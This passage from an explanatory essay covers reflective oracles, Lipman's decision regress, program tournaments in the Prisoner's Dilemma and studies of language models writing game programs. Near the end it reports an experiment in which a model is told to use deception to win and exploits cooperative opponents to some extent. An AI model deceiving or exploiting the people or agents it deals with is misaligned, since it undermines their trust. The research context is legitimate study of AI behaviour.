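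In repeated matching pennies, players who care little about later rounds end up showing each side of the coin about half the time, although nothing requires them to randomise. Two earlier results had suggested this kind of learning was impossible. Dean Foster and Peyton Young had pointed out that a rational player randomises only if both sides of the coin have exactly the same expected payoff, and that tiny random changes to the payoffs would almost always break such a tie. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their theorem excludes changes by arbitrary real numbers, and that the oracle can adjust the players' beliefs so that the payoffs tie exactly.

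John Nachbar's impossibility theorem assumes that every random strategy in the class has a deterministic counterpart, which always picks an action that the random strategy plays with at least some minimum probability. Wyeth and colleagues describe a strategy that has no such counterpart. In round t, it asks the oracle which action the t-th machine on a list of all machines is more likely to take, and does the opposite. A deterministic machine that is 50th on the list therefore picks a different action from the strategy in round 50.

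Players who don't know which game they are playing may fail to learn. In an example from Leike and colleagues, Row repeats heads, heads, tails, while Column always shows heads. Row wins two rounds in three. Column could win every round by showing the opposite of Row's side. But both players are almost certain that any change would leave them with nothing forever, so they never experiment and discover the mistake.

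Leike and colleagues avoid this with Thompson sampling, in which a player draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts on it for a while, and then draws again. The random draws make the player explore. If every player uses Thompson sampling, the probability that a given player's strategy is close to a best reply approaches one. The theorem doesn't give a bound on how many rounds this takes.

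Kusum applies the oracle to data that only partly follow a rule. Suppose every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits follow no computable pattern. The standard Solomonoff predictor can fail to learn this rule, although a rescaled version does. Kusum compares the reflective predictor with a forecaster that uses the rule for even bits and copies the predictor's forecasts for odd bits. The oracle makes this forecaster one of the machines the predictor considers. If describing the forecaster takes 20 bits, including a fixed overhead, the predictor can give the correct even bit a probability of 1/2 or less at most 20 times. The method also works for rules that give only a range of probabilities.

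### Deciding how to decide

A regress can also arise for an agent with no opponent. If finding the best action takes effort, the agent might first choose a procedure for finding it. But choosing the best procedure also takes effort, so the agent might need another procedure for that, and so on. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, asks whether economists can consistently assume that an agent with limited reasoning chooses the best procedure.

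In an example based on Lipman's, one action pays $100. The other pays nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime, and $200 otherwise. The agent has all the information needed to work out which action is better, but doesn't know the answer. It could choose an action immediately or test the number first. If it doesn't know how long the test would take, it could buy a book of algorithms, and it may be unsure whether the book is worth buying.

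Lipman starts with the set of actions and adds every procedure for reducing the agent's uncertainty about them. The agent may be uncertain about these procedures too, so he adds procedures for reducing that uncertainty, and repeats the process. He wants to reach a set that includes every way of reducing the agent's uncertainty about the actions and procedures in it.

Repeating the process once for every whole number generally isn't enough. A procedure might make its first calculation about uncertainty from level 1, its second about uncertainty from level 2, and so on. It belongs to no finite level, because it eventually needs a higher one. Lipman therefore adds a level after all the finite ones, then another after that, and so on. He numbers the levels with ordinals, which extend counting past the whole numbers.

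This process does reach a set that needs no additions. Lipman limits how many levels one calculation can draw on and how many results it can have, although both limits may be infinite. If the sequence of levels is long enough, the levels that a single procedure uses therefore all come before some level in the sequence. Every procedure already appears at an earlier level, so the next level adds nothing. Lipman argues that one can then consistently assume the agent chooses whichever option it believes is best.

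Lipman goes through these levels himself when he builds the model, and the agent only chooses from the finished set. He takes the agent's beliefs about its options as given, however mistaken they are, and proves that a suitable set exists without showing how to construct it.

The set may also include procedures that calculate forever. Lipman allows them partly because the halting problem makes it unreasonable to assume that the agent can tell which procedures halt. An agent could choose an endless procedure because it wrongly expected a quick result. Lipman's theorem still holds if every procedure must stop within a fixed number of steps, and he notes that a deadline would impose such a limit if every calculation took some minimum time. The deadline would then guarantee that the agent acts, which the transfinite construction alone doesn't guarantee.

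### How far an ideal can guide a design

Fallenstein and colleagues accept that real agents have limited computing power, but defend their ideal as a first approximation that is easier to analyse, like the perfect reasoners already common in statistics and economics. The ideal can also help separate the effects of limited computation from the effects of being part of the world one reasons about.

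Matching pennies supports this defence. Even players with a perfect oracle have to be unpredictable, so their unpredictability doesn't come from a lack of computing power. A real program can also follow the ideal strategy by tossing a coin and halting. Designers who know the game in advance can often work out an equilibrium and write it into the program. An oracle is necessary only for a player that must be ready for every possible machine.

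The ideal gives such a player less guidance. Leike and colleagues call their solution purely theoretical but suggest that its computable approximations could lead to practical methods. If a designer stopped the search for an oracle after a million stages, the program would halt, but the theorems about reflective oracles would no longer apply to it. Small errors can also change behaviour completely. If Row's approximation put Column's chance of showing heads at 0.501 instead of 0.5, Row would show heads every time, and an opponent who could foresee this would always win.

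Two players would also have to stop with compatible answers. In the Battle of the Sexes, if both stopped before finishing their searches, Row might choose the board game and Column the hike, and both would get 0. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify the assumption that all players share one oracle. They suggest it may be more reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind.

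They consider the assumption sensible for an agent that predicts only itself. Such an agent plans by forecasting its own later choices, which in turn depend on its forecasts. It can use one oracle for both itself and its surroundings, and it doesn't have to agree on one with other agents. However, it still needs a way to stop calculating before it has to act.

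## Tournaments and language models under time limits

Anyone who organizes a contest between programs has to decide how long each program may run and what a late program scores. Entrants then write their programs with both rules in mind. Users of the forum LessWrong held Prisoner's Dilemma contests between programs in 2013 and 2014, and users of Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, held another.

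| Contest | Language | Time limit | Penalty for a late program | Entries | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong, 2013 | Scheme | 10 seconds a game | It scored as if it had cooperated, and its opponent as if facing a defector | 21 | A program that played at random |
| LessWrong, 2014 | Haskell | 5 seconds a move | Milder than in 2013 | 11 | Two simulating programs, tied |
| Manifold | JavaScript, at most 240 characters | 1 second a move | Disqualification from the whole contest | 62, of which 42 were valid | A simulating program |

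In 2013 and on Manifold, each program received its opponent's source code. In 2014, a program could run its opponent but not read it.

### The 2013 contest

Alex Mennen organised the 2013 contest, in which each program played a single game against each of the other 20. His announcement, *Prisoner's Dilemma (with visible source code) Tournament*, included a sample entry. The entry ran its opponent with the code of a program that always cooperates as input, and cooperated if the opponent did.

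Margaret Sy won with 39 points. Her program ignored its opponent's code and defected at random 80% of the time. The second- and third-place programs also ignored their opponents' code, and each cooperated or defected with equal probability. Random play didn't exploit simple simulators on average. A program that ran Sy's once and copied the result would also defect 80% of the time, independently of her program's move in the game, so both would have the same average payoff.

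Luck explains much of the ranking. Three entrants submitted identical programs that always cooperated, and these scored 24, 26 and 28. According to *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, a reader later ran the contest another 100 times, and the averages of these three programs differed by less than 0.1. Programs by Quinn and selbram came first and second in the reruns, averaging 37.08 and 36.15. Sy's program fell to third with 34.95, and the original runner-up fell to seventh.

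Both of these programs defected against almost everyone. Quinn's, the one that waited nine seconds before defecting, did cooperate with the three unconditional cooperators. Quinn explained that this cooperation was meant to trick entries such as Watson Ladd's. It would probably have tricked the sample entry too, which would have found that Quinn's program cooperated with "play C" and then cooperated with a defector.

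Nobody published a full count of the methods, but according to the comments, at least five programs ran their opponents' code. Four of these had timers, but HonoreDB's did not. It began by running its opponent twice, and Quinn's program waited nine seconds each time, so these two runs alone needed 18 seconds, over the 10-second limit. Another simulator, by nshepperd, crashed whenever it ran a program that itself ran other code, so it failed against other simulators.

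Other entries checked their opponent's text. The program that came last cooperated if the text contained "quine", or if it contained neither "eval" nor "thread". BloodyShrimp's program recorded the length of its opponent's code and defected if the length changed, to catch programs that passed on altered copies of themselves, but it gained mostly from entries that ran simple tests like the one in the sample.

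The entrants also knew how to stop a simulation at random. They discussed the epsilon-grounded program, which they called MimicBot, five years before Oesterheld analysed it. Selbram's entry was a MimicBot that made a one-in-a-hundred random draw and also checked how its opponent reproduced its own code. Selbram had expected many more MimicBots and much more mutual cooperation, but in the original run selbram's program defected every time against the actual entries.

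The ranking is therefore poor evidence on whether prediction helps programs cooperate. One reader examined the programs that had cooperated with selbram's and found that all but two would always have cooperated with a constant defector. Another program, an unconditional cooperator, ranked fairly high when its entrant tested it before submission against Python versions of the strategies people were discussing. The programs actually submitted differed from those strategies, and the three unconditional cooperators came 16th, 17th and 18th in the 100 repeated runs.

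A commenter asked whether a later contest should use a language that allows only primitive recursion, a restricted form of calculation in which every program halts. Another commenter objected that no program in such a language could simulate every valid opponent, and many entries had relied on simulation.

### Quick programs in 2014

Another LessWrong user organised the successor in 2014. Each pair of programs played 100 rounds, and a program could run its opponent from any history it chose. The lower-scoring half then dropped out, and the rest played again until one program remained or several tied. The organiser repeated the contest 1,000 times, which greatly reduced the effect of luck.

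At least seven of the eleven programs, including the top four, simulated their opponents. CheeseBot and DavidMonRoBot each won or shared the win in 968 of the 1,000 contests. DavidMonRoBot used a few hundred milliseconds of its five seconds to work out how the opponent would respond to cooperation and to defection. It defected if a defection would go unpunished and otherwise played tit for tat.

DavidMonRoBot kept its simulations short so that other programs could simulate it without timing out. This was sensible because the third-place program defected whenever its simulation of an opponent didn't finish, even if the opponent would eventually have cooperated.

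The leading programs almost always cooperated with each other, apart from some defections near the last round. This cooperation can't all be attributed to simulation, because tit for tat can support cooperation over 100 rounds without predicting anything. But simulation did help programs find opponents that never punished defection.

Tests before the deadline also revealed a problem with nested time limits. A test program meant to do the opposite of its simulated opponent scored 500 to 0 against one of the sample simulators, which its author couldn't explain. Another user traced the result to the timing command, which caught every error raised inside it, including the signal that a different timer had run out, so the wrong simulation could register the time-out. Even with the user's proposed repair, the result could depend on which of several timers expired first.

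### One second and 240 characters

Isaac King organised the contest *Which <=240 character program wins the iterated prisoner's dilemma?* on Manifold. Each match consisted of between 1 and 100 games, and the programs had access to the history of the match and each other's code. In each game, both programs received 2 if they cooperated and 1 if they defected. If only one defected, it received 3 and the other received 0. King averaged these payoffs over each match, so a long match counted no more than a short one.

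King removed eight of the 62 entries before play, mostly for altering variables outside their own code. He removed another twelve during play. Of these, eight had syntax errors, three returned something other than 0 or 1, and one simulated a rival. None of the twelve timed out. The rival was apparently a trap that shut down the whole contest when it detected a simulation. It could detect one because the function King provided for running other programs worked slightly differently from the real game. Under the rules, the program that had started the simulation was responsible for the shutdown.

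A user called Multicore won with 85 points. If all 42 programs had always cooperated, each would have scored 84, and no other program reached that total. Before each move, Multicore's program ran its opponent three times:

1. It ran the opponent on the actual history to find its next move.
2. It ran the opponent again as if Multicore's program had just defected once.
3. It ran the opponent a third time as if Multicore's program had defected twice in a row.

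If the results were C, D and D, the opponent was ready to cooperate and would punish defection, so Multicore's program played tit for tat. In nearly every other case, it defected.

In all three simulations, the opponent received the code of tit for tat instead of Multicore's own. If the opponent ran this code, it got an answer at once, so there was no regress. An opponent could defeat this test by cooperating with tit for tat and defecting against Multicore's program, but Multicore had submitted the program privately, so nobody could prepare for it. Multicore also wrote a new version of King's function for running other programs, and the trap couldn't distinguish simulations run with it from the real game.

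Prediction earned Multicore's program more points than cooperation alone would have. Tit for tat cooperates with the same kinds of opponent as Multicore's program, but it scored 66 points and came tenth. Multicore's program could also defect against opponents that wouldn't retaliate. The unconditional cooperator came last with 42 points.

Some programs were entered only to help another. Each person could submit three programs, and Multicore's own analysis found four that cooperated only with certain rivals and happened to help the winner. Three of them came from a user called roma, who had bet on the program they helped. Benjamin Cosman, who came second, had two helper programs of his own. This help inflated the scores, but Multicore calculated that the top five would have finished in the same order without it.

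Filan came third in this contest. He told Oesterheld in February 2026 that many entrants had searched their opponent's code for text that would mean cooperation on its own. He doubted that this made sense on reflection, but thought it was better than nothing for a program that couldn't do much computation. The public entries fit his description. One cooperated if its opponent's code contained "r = 1", the instruction to cooperate, and another if the code was longer than 15 characters. A defector could pass the first test by including "r = 1" in a comment. The programs in second, third and fourth place had hard-coded responses to particular rivals, which was possible because most entries were public before the deadline.

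Oesterheld remembered the earlier LessWrong contest in much the same way. He thought its winner had contained particular words and then defected anyway. That description fits selbram's program, not Sy's random one. Because selbram's program contained the word "quine", the last-placed program cooperated with it, and selbram's defected.

### What the penalty rewards

A text check takes almost no time, so it becomes more attractive as the penalty for lateness increases. The scores on Manifold give a rough idea of the trade-off. Suppose an entrant could submit either tit for tat, which would score 66, or a simulator, which would score 85 if it avoided disqualification. The simulator would be the better choice only if its total risk of disqualification was below about 22%, or about 0.6% for each of 41 rivals. In 2013, a time-out affected only one game out of 20, so entrants could take more risks.

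For a sequel on Manifold, King gave late programs a score of 0 for the game instead of disqualifying them. A late program's opponent gets 3, the highest payoff in the game, whatever it plays, so a program can gain by making its opponent late. Mennen had designed his payoffs to prevent this.

Programs in the sequel can protect themselves by giving each simulation its own time limit. Multicore tried this, but simulations of even simple programs often failed to finish within 200 milliseconds, and starting a separate process for each one took too long. Multicore concluded that simulation was unreliable under the new rules, which leaves entrants with text checks and the history of play.

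If the prize depends on rank, a timeout penalty can reward delay even when it gives the opponent no extra points. Quinn's delay earned no points, but anyone who timed out might drop below Quinn in the ranking. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, Oesterheld warns that such prizes encourage entrants to harm their rivals. He guesses that this matters little in simple Prisoner's Dilemma contests, which offer few easy ways to do harm. A time limit offers one, although the victim rarely loses more than a point or two.

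Oesterheld suggests splitting the entrants into two groups. Each program would play only against the other group and compete for rank only within its own, so no program could improve its rank by lowering an opponent's score. But each program would meet about half as many opponents, which would make its score less informative. He also points out that prizes for the top few places favour risky strategies, which may help explain why random programs did so well in the single run of 2013.

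The time limits served their basic purpose, since all three contests produced a result. But a time-out doesn't show whether a program would have run forever. Quinn's program was only slow, and HonoreDB's timed out because it was waiting for Quinn's. Syntax errors and crashes were also more common in the records than time-outs. The evidence about cooperation is weaker still, because it depends on which few dozen enthusiasts entered and how well they knew the programming language.

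### Programs written by language models

Many people submitted simple programs for these games because of the effort involved, but language models can write programs without that effort. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether models understand such programs. They took 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from an existing library and asked 12 models to predict, from each strategy's code, whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers ran every strategy to find the correct answer.

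The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time. Its accuracy was 88% when the researchers removed comments and descriptive class names, and 84.2% when they replaced every name with a meaningless string. Asking a model to reason step by step helped considerably. Mistral Small's accuracy, for example, rose from 40.2%, which is worse than guessing, to 79.7%. The models made more mistakes on the 85 strategies that used randomness. All 12 models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

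This task can't produce a regress, because the opponent's behaviour is fixed. A model also predicts without running the code, so it can give an answer about a program that would take too long to simulate, but the answer may be wrong. Unlike bounded FairBot, a program that relied on predictions with a 12% error rate could be exploited.

In the second experiment, the model Kimi K2 wrote programs for both players. Each pair of players submitted new programs ten times, and each time the programs played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma or the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, two players move around a grid and collect coins of two colours. A player gains 1 for a coin of their own colour and loses 2 when the other player takes one. Before writing each new program, the model received the opponent's previous program and the results so far.

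The researchers gave the model one of three aims: to maximise its payoff, to maximise it without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, or to maximise it using deception where that helped. They ran each pairing ten times. Players generally earned most against opponents with the second, cooperative aim. Players with the other two aims exploited cooperative players to some extent, but those told to deceive didn't clearly outperform their opponents.

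The programs relied most on the opponent's code in the first submission and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they became simpler and settled on variants of tit for tat, which look only at past moves and halt at once. The model still responded to its opponent between submissions, by analysing a program that was already fixed. Another model, GPT-4o, classified only 9.9% of the later programs as showing no reaction to the opponent's previous one. Because each program responded to an earlier one, the two players could adapt to each other without a regress.

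One program for the Coin Game did predict its opponent's moves while it ran. For each of its possible moves, it assumed the opponent would reply greedily, and it chose the move with the best result. It looked only one reply ahead and used its own simple model of the opponent instead of the opponent's code, so this prediction couldn't lead to nested simulations.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average payoffs to model a population in which more successful types become more common. In the Coin Game, the payoff-maximising type took over from every mixed starting point. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over, depending on the initial mix. These results come from one model playing two games, and the model may have learned about tit for tat from its training data.

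In their main text, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner report no endless recursion, time-outs or other failures to halt. They also don't say how many programs failed to run, or what a player scored when its program failed. The lack of reported failures is therefore only weak evidence that the model's programs always halted.

In experiments from 2026, Duclaux and colleagues varied how much programs know about each other. Instead of the opponent's code, a program receives a list of possible opponents with a probability for each. The list ranges from identifying the opponent with certainty to being the same for every opponent, which gives no information. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, more information increased both the amount of cooperation that could last in equilibrium and the amount that evolved in a population. Because the programs again come from a mutually halting set, the experiments can't show how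 often freely written programs would fail to halt.
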